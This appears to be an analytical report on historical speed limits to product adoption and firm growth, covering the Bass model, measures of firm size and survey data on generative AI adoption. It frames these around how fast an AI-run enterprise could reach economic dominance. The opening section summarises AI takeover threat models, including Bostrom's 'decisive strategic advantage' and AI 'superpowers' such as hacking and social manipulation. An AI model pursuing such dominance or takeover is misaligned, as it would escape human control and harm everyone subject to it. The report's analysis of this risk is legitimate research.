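# Historical speed limits on product adoption and firm growth, and what they imply for an AI-run enterprise

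## What is being measured, and what would count as economic power

Young firms and new products can grow very fast, but nearly all of them slow down as they get bigger. Economists and marketing researchers have measured this since the 1950s, mostly to forecast sales or to explain why some firms become large. Their findings now also bear on AI-run enterprises, firms in which AI systems do the managing and most of the work, whoever owns them. This report uses the findings to consider how long such an enterprise would need to become economically dominant if it had to win customers, revenue and capital as other firms do, by selling things that people want and reinvesting the proceeds.

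This question is part of a longer debate about whether an AI system, or a small group in control of one, could come to dominate the world. The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has such an advantage when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the idea is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because the dominant party might have to be safe from present and future attacks.

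*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI seize control, including hacking and social manipulation. Another is economic productivity, which the AI could use to make money to spend on the takeover. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a purely economic route, in which a country, or conceivably one company, grows until it outproduces everyone else put together, without attacking anybody or breaking an international norm. Forethought tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably do this if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. It considers this outcome plausible but unlikely for a single company.

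### Six measures of size

A firm can be big in users, revenue, value added, profit, capital or market share, and it may lead on one of these while trailing badly on another. Amazon, the world's largest company by revenue, publishes enough detail to show how far these measures can diverge.

The number of people who have ever signed up for a product can only rise, so the more careful measure is active users, the people who used it within a stated period. The count depends on the period chosen, which can differ even within one company. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) counts a shopper as active after one order in twelve months, but counts a customer of AWS, its cloud-computing arm, as active only after some use in the past month.

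Revenue is what customers pay, but the headline figure for fast-growing firms is usually run-rate revenue, which is a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a year. AWS took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon (2026) reported as a run rate of $184 billion. Over the preceding four quarters, AWS had taken in about $161 billion. The gap is wider when growth is faster. For a firm that triples every year, a run rate based on the latest month is nearly 60% above the revenue of the past twelve months. Accounting rules also make revenue harder to compare across firms. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, points out that when customers buy AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut.

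Value added is revenue minus what the firm pays other firms for goods and services. It covers wages, wear on machines, taxes on production and the owners' return. Profit is what remains for the owners after all costs, and it can be very misleading. Amazon's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 was $27.5 billion, but its net income was $62.6 billion because it booked $53.4 billion of other income before tax, primarily from its investments in Anthropic and none of it from shoppers or cloud customers. A firm can also report large profits and still have no spare cash. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in as cash.

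Capital is what the firm owns and can put to work. Amazon had $1.1 trillion in total assets at the end of June, including $446 billion of property and equipment. Market share is a firm's share of the sales in one market. It depends heavily on how one defines the market, and a firm can have all the sales in a market that is unimportant.

None of these amounts to power in Bostrom's sense. Users can leave, and most revenue goes to expenses. Amazon took in $200.6 billion in the second quarter and had operating expenses of $173.1 billion. Governments can tax profits, break up a monopoly or seize a factory, and Forethought expects that a company on course to outgrow the world would give them very strong national-security reasons to intervene. But economic concentration could also weaken the institutions that would have to intervene. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, explores an unlikely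 but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. On this route, economic size looks more like a precondition for power than power itself. It becomes power once others cannot do without the enterprise or can no longer stop it.

### Why revenue is not GDP

Comparisons between companies and countries often go wrong by setting a company's revenue against a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which is based on value added. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Their revenues add up to $7, but the economy has produced $4 worth of bread. Adding up the value added gives the right total, with $1 from the farmer, $1 from the miller and $2 from the baker. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) reproduces the World Bank's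 definition of GDP as the gross value added of all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies.

If the farmer, miller and baker merged, their combined revenue would fall from $7 to $4, even though they produced just as much bread. Revenue therefore depends partly on where the boundaries between firms lie, which matters for an enterprise that might choose to make its own inputs.

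Fortune (2026), for example, describes the combined 2025 revenue of the world's 500 largest companies, $43.1 trillion, as more than one-third of world GDP. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not the companies' share of world output, because much of that revenue paid for inputs that other firms produced. The same companies' profits were $3.39 trillion, about 3% of world GDP. Their actual share of output lies somewhere between those two percentages.

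Amazon's second-quarter revenue was $200.6 billion, and its cost of sales was $95.8 billion. Value added can't be calculated exactly from these figures, because cost of sales includes some of Amazon's own wages and other lines of the accounts include some purchased services. A fair guess is half of revenue, which would mean Amazon produces about 0.3% of world output. Dividing its revenue by world GDP would give 0.6%.

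### The arithmetic of growth

If a quantity grows by the same factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it is the starting amount times *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to a target and taking logarithms gives the time needed:

time to target = ln(target / start) / ln(*g*)

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the annual growth factor, so *g* = 3 means tripling each year. A firm growing 3× a year takes 2.1 years to grow tenfold (2.30/1.10) and about seven and a half months to double. At 1.3× a year, it takes 8.8 years to grow tenfold (2.30/0.26) and about 2.6 years to double.

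The time needed to reach a target depends on the logarithm of its size, so a large error in the target changes the estimate little when growth is fast. At 3× a year, setting the target ten times too low makes the estimate only 2.1 years too short. An error in the growth factor matters far more. For example, You and Bye extrapolate AI revenue at 3× a year from roughly one-thousandth of the world economy to the whole of it and get about six years. They call this calculation very naive, and its result depends almost entirely on growth staying at 3×.

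A firm's growth rate usually does not stay constant. The natural expectation for a maturing industry is that growth falls from 3× a year to 2×, then to 1.5×, then to 1.2× or 1.3× (You and Bye). A firm that spent one year at each of the first three rates and then continued at 1.3× would take 3.4 years to grow tenfold, compared with 2.1 years at a steady 3×.

A target set as a share of the world economy also rises as that economy grows. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Dividing the firm's annual growth factor by the world's, 1.031, corrects for this, provided both are in constant prices. The correction makes little difference for a firm growing at 3× a year, but at 1.3× it lengthens the 8.8 years to 9.9.

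### Three yardsticks

The lowest of three useful targets is the revenue of the largest existing company. An enterprise that passed it would be very large, but still a familiar kind of company. Amazon's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 was about $797 billion. It overtook Walmart, which had been the largest company by revenue for more than a decade. Walmart sold $713.2 billion in the year to January 2026, according to TTNews' *Amazon Dethrones Walmart as World’s Biggest Company by Sales*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that no business had ever reached a trillion dollars of revenue, and that Amazon might have two that do within five to ten years.

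One percent of world output is a larger target than it sounds. In April 2026 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* put world output for the year at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. The October forecast, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is just over $128 trillion, so 1% is about $1.3 trillion of value added. A firm like Amazon, with value added at around half of revenue, would need some $2.6 trillion in sales to get there. (The IMF's April total is much higher, $222.8 trillion, at purchasing power parities, which correct for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates suit the present purpose better, because a firm pays market prices for chips and machines.)

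Half of world output, about $64 trillion, is more than the United States and China produce together. Forethought's argument for a threshold of one half rests on a model in which growth speeds up with size, so that an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. In that model, a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest by itself, because the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster still. A country with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest. If all economies instead grew exponentially at the same rate, shares would never change and one half would have no special meaning. The threshold also matters much less if laggards can copy the leader's technology, which is the point on which Forethought is least certain.

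An enterprise would need $64 trillion of output to make up half of the world economy if it took over existing production. If it instead added new output while the rest of the world economy stayed the same, it would need $128 trillion, which is one more doubling.

Forethought applies the same threshold to physical capital because a company with a monopoly on the best AI would control nearly all of the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour but would still need machines and factories to produce half of the world's goods. The world's productive capital outside such a company is worth roughly $400 trillion. Amazon's property and equipment is worth about 0.1% of that.

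| Yardstick | Current figure | Quantity | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company | $0.8 trillion a year | Revenue | Amazon |
| 1% of world output | $1.3 trillion a year | Value added | Voronoi, from the IMF |
| Half of world output | $64 trillion a year, or $128 trillion if all of it is new | Value added | Voronoi, from the IMF |
| Half of productive capital | More than $400 trillion | Capital owned | Forethought |

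### What a "speed limit" can be

A claim that firms cannot grow faster than some rate may rest on a record, on a typical rate, or on a mechanism.

A record is the fastest case so far, so it can only go up, and it tends to go up as more firms try. A typical rate, or base rate, is how often comparable firms have managed a given speed. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year (You and Bye). That is a sound reason to bet against the next such company growing that fast, but it doesn't make such growth impossible, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown much faster. Analysts at Exponential View called growth of this kind at multi-billion-dollar scale "something previously thought impossible" (quoted in You and Bye), but people who thought so had mistaken a base rate for a limit.

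A speed limit, in the strict sense, is a mechanism that prevents faster growth. Consider a firm that earns 20% a year on its capital, reinvests all of it and takes no outside money. Its capital grows at 1.2× a year, and better salesmanship can speed that up only by raising the return. The firm could grow faster by borrowing or selling shares. Even a strict limit therefore holds only under certain conditions, and an AI-run enterprise may not meet the conditions that limited earlier firms. A shortage of experienced managers slows a firm that needs human managers, but the months it takes to build a power station slow any firm that needs the electricity, including one run by AI.

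## The S-curve and the Bass model of adoption

Many people don't buy a new product until they have seen others use it. This is the usual explanation for the S-curve, in which cumulative adoption rises slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. If this explanation is right, it also implies a limit on how fast a product can spread, because each wave of buyers waits for the one before.

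The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised this account in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He divided adopters into five groups by how early they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). The percentages come from a bell curve of adoption dates, which Rogers cut at the average and at one or two standard deviations from it. Agricultural researchers had described similar groups among farmers in the 1950s, and their innovators tended to have larger farms, more education and more willingness to take risks. The groups describe the order in which people adopt, but not how fast adoption spreads. Because each group is a fixed share of everyone who will ever adopt, nobody can tell where the early majority ends until adoption is over.

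### Bass's equation

The marketing professor Frank Bass turned the idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). The paper cites Rogers's book and a 1960 book on population models in ecology and epidemiology. Its equation treats adoption much like the spread of an infection, except that advertising can also lead people to adopt.

Let *F* be the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. Bass assumed that people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of *p* + *qF*, which starts at *p* and rises in a straight line as others adopt. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − *F*, can still adopt, so

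d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The innovation coefficient, *p*, is the rate of adoption that does not depend on earlier adopters. The imitation coefficient, *q*, determines how much earlier adopters add to that rate, through word of mouth or because others see the product in use. The market potential, *m*, is the number of people who will eventually adopt, so *mF* have adopted so far. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) restates the equation as a rule for one person. Each year the mass media persuade that person with probability *p*, and friends do so with probability *q* times the fraction of them who already have the product.

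If *q* is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and then decays exponentially. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the logistic, d*F*/d*t* = *qF*(1 − *F*), which biologists use to model populations limited by food. Growth then requires some initial adopters, and while *F* is small their number grows by a factor of e^*q* a year. At *q* = 0.38, a commonly cited average, that factor is only about 1.5. A product that spread by imitation alone would need a *q* of about 1.1 to triple its users in a year.

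To solve the full equation, one collects everything containing *F* on one side and integrates from *F* = 0 at launch. The result is the time it takes to reach any level of adoption:

*t* = [ln(1 + (*q*/*p*)*F*) − ln(1 − *F*)] / (*p* + *q*)

Rearranging gives the level of adoption at any time:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

New adoptions peak when (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) is largest, which happens at *F* = 1/2 − *p*/(2*q*), a little short of half the market. Putting that value into the expression for *t* gives

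time of peak adoption = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is larger than *q*, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

### Eleven durables and a forecast for colour television

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, goods that households buy rarely and keep for years. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, though on historical data. His forecast for colour television was a harder test because he made it before sales peaked. According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile reprinted by a professional society he once led, he predicted in 1966 that sales would peak in 1968 at around seven million sets or slightly less. Sales were booming at the time, and manufacturers had built capacity for 14 million. Sales did peak in 1968, and some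 of the manufacturers went out of business.

The forecast was right about the timing, but that doesn't establish why sales stopped rising. Bass's equation doesn't include price, which Time magazine thought was the biggest reason for the slump in 1967. Time reported that year that sales had jumped from 2.7 million sets in 1965 to 4.7 million in 1966, and that manufacturers had counted on more than 7 million for 1967 before cutting their estimates by a million. Philco-Ford, which offered a set for $299, had increased its first-half sales by 65%.

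Later researchers fitted the curve to many more products and services in many countries, so often that Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995) called it an empirical generalisation in *Diffusion of New Products*. So the shape is well established, at least for products that succeeded.

### How long adoption takes

The most commonly cited averages, *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year, go back to Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. (Several researchers had used the same data, so these are not 213 independent cases.)

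Suppose a product with these coefficients has a market potential of 100 million people. About 3.6 million adopt it in the first year. The adoption rate peaks after 6.2 years at 11 million people a year, when about 46 million have the product. The product reaches 10% of its market after 2.3 years and 90% about 9.5 years later, at 11.8 years.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion* summarises a 2007 review by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in which the mean of *p* ranges from 0.0007 to 0.03 and the mean of *q* from 0.38 to 0.53. The popular pair combines the highest mean *p* with the lowest mean *q*. A lower *p* mostly delays the start of adoption. With the review's averages for developed countries, 0.001 for *p* and 0.51 for *q*, the peak comes only after 12.2 years, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes 8.6 years, not very different from the earlier figure.

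Multiplying both coefficients by a number *k* makes the right-hand side of Bass's equation *k* times larger at every level of adoption, so every stage takes 1/*k* of the time. Getting from 10% to 90% in one year would require coefficients about 9.5 times the usual ones, or *p* = 0.29 and *q* = 3.6. Raising only one coefficient speeds up some stages much more than others.

| Coefficients (per year) | Time to peak | From 10% to 90% |
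|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 | 6.2 years | 9.5 years |
| *p* ten times larger | 0.35 years | 4.2 years |
| *q* ten times larger | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Both 9.5 times larger | 0.65 years | 1 year |

Raising *p* tenfold brings the peak forward to about four months after launch, but the later buyers still take years to adopt. To reach nearly its whole market in one year by raising *p* alone, a firm would have to make it about 65 times larger. If Bass was right about why people adopt, a firm that wants to grow that fast has to get its users to recruit other users.

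### What could raise the coefficients

Advertising is the most obvious way to raise *p*. Muller and Peres report in *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field, that *p* tends to be higher in countries where more people have access to mass media, usually measured by television ownership. An AI-run enterprise could plausibly raise *p* further by writing a separate pitch for every potential customer or switching the product on for an installed base. Free trials and products that need no installation should raise both coefficients, since anyone who hears of the product from an advertisement or a friend can try it at once.

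*q* depends more on the product. *The Bass Model In Action*, a short collection of cases, describes how the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders in 1980 to estimate the coefficients for solar batteries. The department concluded that the technology was not yet robust enough for users to recommend it, a problem that publicity could not have fixed. According to the collection, the department postponed a wide introduction until the batteries improved.

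Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, raise *q* once there are enough users but can hold adoption back before then. Muller and Peres point out that a buyer of such a product has to believe both that it is good and that enough other people have it. They also note that the earliest adopters are worth more to a firm than later ones because they start longer chains of recommendations, so it can make sense to give the product away at first.

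A price cut makes adoption more attractive however somebody heard about the product. In a generalised version of the model that Bass, Krishnan and Jain proposed in 1994, changes in price and advertising multiply the whole rate of adoption:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) × *x*(*t*)

Without any change in price or advertising, *x* is 1. Each 1% cut in price or 1% increase in advertising adds a fixed amount to it. To hold *x* at 9.5 by halving the price every year, a firm would need each 1% cut to speed up adoption by 17%, which is hard to believe of any product. But the calculation may underestimate how fast cheap products spread, because this version of the model ignores price levels, which Muller and Peres list among its limitations. A product that is free from the first day gets no increase in *x* from its price.

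When price falls by the same percentage every year, *x* is constant and the generalised model reduces to the original one. That may be why Bass's equation fits so well without a price term. The usual *p* and *q* may also already include the effect of steadily falling prices, so a firm can't count ordinary price cuts as an extra source of speed.

### Why early forecasts of the ceiling fail

Forecasters have to estimate *p*, *q* and *m* from the sales they have seen so far. If *N* people have adopted, Bass's equation becomes

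new adopters per year = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*m*)*N*²

The last term eventually bends the curve over, but it is tiny at first. In the worked example, it lowers sales by about 2% when adoption reaches 5% of the market, an effect that ordinary noise in sales figures can easily hide. Very different ceilings therefore fit the early data about equally well.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined how the estimates for twelve innovations changed as they added later data. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, estimated *m* rose by roughly 5% and *q* fell by 10%. The estimates drifted in the same way on data simulated from the Bass model itself, where the model was correct. Under realistic conditions, a forecaster could estimate *m* 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. More flexible models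 with extra parameters made the drift worse. They also noticed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted, so a forecaster who trusts it will repeatedly conclude that the market is nearly full.

*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, fits the model to 35 quarters of iPhone sales, up to early 2016. The fit puts peak sales in the 36th quarter and lifetime sales at 2.08 billion phones. Apple announced in July 2025 that it had shipped its three-billionth iPhone. Many of those phones replaced older ones, and the Bass model was never meant to count replacements, but the chapter fitted it to total sales, so the 2.08 billion estimate includes them.

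Early estimates of the ceiling can also be too high. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimated ceiling falls as more data come in when adoption has a longer late tail than a Bass curve. A forecaster with only early data can't easily tell which kind of curve adoption will follow. According to the notes in *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, stable estimates require data that include the peak, and by then the forecaster no longer needs the model.

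### S-curves without imitation

A deeper problem is that an S-curve is not evidence of imitation. Suppose people never talk to each other, and each household buys a gadget once its price falls below 1% of the household's income. As the price steadily falls, the few rich households buy first, then the many in the middle within a short time, and finally the few poor ones. Cumulative adoption follows an S-curve, and fitting the Bass model to it would give a substantial *q*.

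Bemmaor made this point formally in 1994 with a model in which people differ in their propensity to buy. The Bass curve is a special case of this model, so even a perfect fit to Bass's equation can't show whether buyers copied one another. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, found that purchasing power, demographics and the type of product explain nearly all the variation in how fast households adopted the products he studied, including the change in speed over time. This is consistent with the income explanation but doesn't rule out imitation.

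An AI-run enterprise would need to respond differently to each mechanism. If people are waiting for recommendations, it could speed up adoption with a better product and clever referral schemes. If they are waiting until they can afford the product or have a use for it, referrals will do little, and the enterprise has to cut the price or change what the product does.

### What the equation leaves out

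Bass took *m* as given, so the equation doesn't explain why one product ends up with 5% of households and another with 95%. It also assumes that every member of the market eventually adopts. The usual coefficients come mostly from products that succeeded, and Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on them will look favourable for any new product. Appel, Libai and Muller (2019), summarised in *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, studied downloads of open-source software and found that the S-curve was typical of popular programs, but that less popular ones often declined from the day they came out.

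Adoption can also be slower to start than the Bass model predicts. Muller and Peres cite a study by Golder and Tellis of 31 American product categories. Those launched after the Second World War took an average of six years to reach takeoff, the point where rapid growth begins, and takeoff came at an average of 1.7% of market potential. With the usual coefficients, a Bass curve passes 1.7% after six months. The equation doesn't account for the extra years, when hardly anyone was imitating earlier buyers. It also doesn't account for supply limits, such as those in 1966, when, according to Time, makers of colour televisions could hardly keep up with demand.

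For software and other services, the Bass model's most serious omission is that people leave. The model treats adopters as permanent, which is reasonable for a refrigerator. According to Muller and Peres, most researchers nevertheless modelled services the same way and ignored customer losses. Suppose that in the worked example 20% of users give up the product each year and become potential customers again. Active users then level off at about 54% of *m*. The curve still looks like an S, but its ceiling now depends on how well the firm keeps its users, so the firm could raise it without reaching anyone new.

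### Successive S-curves

Firms rarely leave a product alone once its curve flattens. They improve it or replace it, and growth may start again. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, extended the model to high-technology products that come in generations. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the Bass curves of two generations, with *F*₂ starting when the second is launched, and let *m*₂ be the number of customers whom only the second can attract. Then

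users of the first generation = *m*₁*F*₁ × (1 − *F*₂)

users of the second generation = *F*₂ × (*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*₁)

The second generation takes customers from the first and brings in new ones. Adding the two lines gives *m*₁*F*₁ + *m*₂*F*₂, so the total is the sum of two S-curves. The model performed best in Norton and Bass's work when *p* and *q* stayed the same across generations and only the market potential grew.

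Suppose an improved version of the earlier product, which had 100 million potential users, launches after eight years and appeals to another 100 million people. Fourteen years after the first launch, there are about 140 million users in total. Without the new version, there would be 96 million and very little growth left. The second curve would look larger if it counted sales instead of users, because many buyers of the new version already had the old one. Norton and Bass did not separate these upgraders from people who skipped the old version. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (Jiang and Jain, 2012) later separated the two groups.

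The ceiling can also rise as related technologies develop. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models each technology as growing logistically towards a limit that rises in this way, so growth stalls and then resumes. Their example is the microprocessor, whose clock speed flattened out while the number of transistors kept climbing, because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. They designed the equations to reproduce such plateaus, so the model illustrates how a ceiling can move but can't be used to predict how far the next one will. When they add investment to the model, too much of it produces booms and busts.

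A flattening curve is evidence of a ceiling for one product, at its present quality and price, among the people it can currently reach. Anyone who claims a more general ceiling needs a separate argument that *m* cannot rise. With hindsight, one can draw almost any record of growth as a series of S-curves, but that does not guarantee another curve will follow. A forecast of renewed growth is uninformative unless the forecaster can name the next product and who would buy it. The number of people alive sets a firm limit on how many can use a product, but not on how much each person uses it or pays for it.

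## Whether adoption has become faster, and how deep use goes

The historical record mostly supports the common belief that new products spread faster than they used to. But it also shows that a technology can reach a country or a firm quickly and then see very little use.

### From hybrid corn to household appliances

Zvi Griliches measured the speed of adoption before Bass published his equation. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in different parts of the United States. He described each curve by the date when hybrids reached 10% of the land, the speed of the climb and the ceiling, which is the share at which adoption levelled off. In Iowa, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took about four years. In parts of the South, the climb began years later and took about twice as long, and the ceiling was lower. Griliches attributed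 the late starts mostly to the seed companies, which had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began where they could sell the most. The speed and the ceiling depended on how much farmers gained by switching.

Edwin Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Half the firms took 7.8 years on average to adopt an innovation, ranging from under one year to fifteen. Firms adopted faster when an innovation was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their size. More recent innovations tended to spread faster, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance.

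Over longer periods, adoption has clearly accelerated, at least as measured by when a technology first arrives in a country. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the arrival date from the shape of each country's later usage curve. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag fell from more than a century for steamships to under ten years for the internet.

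In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but falling further behind in how much they use it once they have it. In their model, differences in arrival dates explain a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in depth of use explain the twentieth-century gap. Anyone with an internet connection can try AI on the day of its release, but we can infer very little about its economic effect from its arrival date.

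The best measurement of acceleration within one country comes from Van den Bulte's study of household adoption of 31 electrical durables in the United States from 1923 to 1996. He estimates that a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. That is an increase in speed of about 2% a year. Purchasing power and the study's other factors account for nearly all of the increase, so little of it can be attributed to people becoming generally more eager to try new things. An enterprise therefore can't assume that adoption will keep speeding up by itself. But making a product free immediately removes the obstacle of affordability, which rising incomes took decades to reduce.

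### Counting from the first mass-market product

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, is the obvious modern test of whether adoption has become faster. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modelled their questions on a US government survey that had asked people since 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. They asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, in a second question, about use outside work. Respondents first read a definition with examples such as ChatGPT. The quarter who had never heard of generative AI skipped the remaining questions and were counted as non-users.

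About 10,300 people aged 18 to 64 answered the survey in August and November 2024. They came from an online panel, which might attract people who like technology, so Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the working-age population. They also compared their results with a Pew survey that had recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access, and found similar ChatGPT use.

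Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI. Computer use was 20% three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981. Internet use reached 20% two years after 1995 and 60% after seven. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same research, reports that AI took about two years to reach nearly 40%, the internet about five and the PC about twelve.

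Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34% of people used AI, compared with 5% who had used a computer at the same stage. At work the figures were close, at 27% for AI after two years and 25% for computers after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revised the estimates upwards in the version published in *Management Science* in 2026. It puts overall use in late 2024 at 45% and concludes that adoption has been faster than for the PC at work too.

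The newest figures, from May 2026, are higher again. By then, 62% of working-age adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the team's later work.

All these comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. They mention that three popular computers, including the Apple II, had already come out in 1977. Counting from then, the PC took seven years to reach 20% instead of three, and AI's lead over it grows. Generative AI could also be dated from 2020, when OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. It would then have taken about six years to reach 62%, compared with seven years for the internet to reach 60%, and most of its lead over the internet disappears. Counting from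 the "first mass-market product" leaves out the slow years before a technology takes off, because such a product is by definition one that became popular.

AI's exceptional speed also came almost entirely at the beginning. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a factor of only 1.2 a year. On a logistic curve, that pace implies a climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about 11 years if the ceiling is 100%, or about eight if it is 80%. Both are slower than Van den Bulte's typical product of 1980. A fast start followed by slower growth is roughly what the Bass model predicts for a product with a very high innovation coefficient and an ordinary imitation coefficient.

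### How much people use it

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user in these surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's November 2026 overview, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. If 62% of working-age adults are users, roughly 15% of that age group use it daily.

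Use at work is shallower still when one counts hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures from the same quarterly survey:

| Measure | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that users say it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of hours grew nearly 1.3× a year, a little faster than the number of users but far less than the 3× a year at which You and Bye extrapolated AI revenue. Some of that difference arises because the survey covers only the United States. Some may also arise because the survey measures the hours in which a person uses AI. An AI agent that works overnight on its own adds nothing to those hours, though its owner pays for every step. Surveys of people's time will therefore miss more and more of the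 use that matters most to an AI-run enterprise.

AI use is also limited within occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption above 50%, and none had adoption above 70%. Many people therefore do the same work as AI users without using AI, even though they could try it for free.

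### Why figures for firms range from 25% to nearly 90%

Estimates of how many firms use AI disagree so badly that one can support almost any view of its speed by choosing among them.

| Source | Date | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Oct.–Nov. 2026 | A US firm says it used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp | Sept. 2026 | A firm in Ramp's data paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
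| Executives in four countries | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | A senior executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |
| US executives | Nov. 2025 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | A respondent says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure comes from a survey the bureau runs every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the figure rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

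The survey gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when the same answers were weighted by employment.

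The wording of the question matters about as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which led firms to leave out marketing, administration and accounting. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The St. Louis Fed thinks a single general question may still miss firms that would recognise a specific technology on a list, such as the eight in the main European survey. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). This seems to have made little difference, as the reported share dipped by less than half a percentage point and then recovered.

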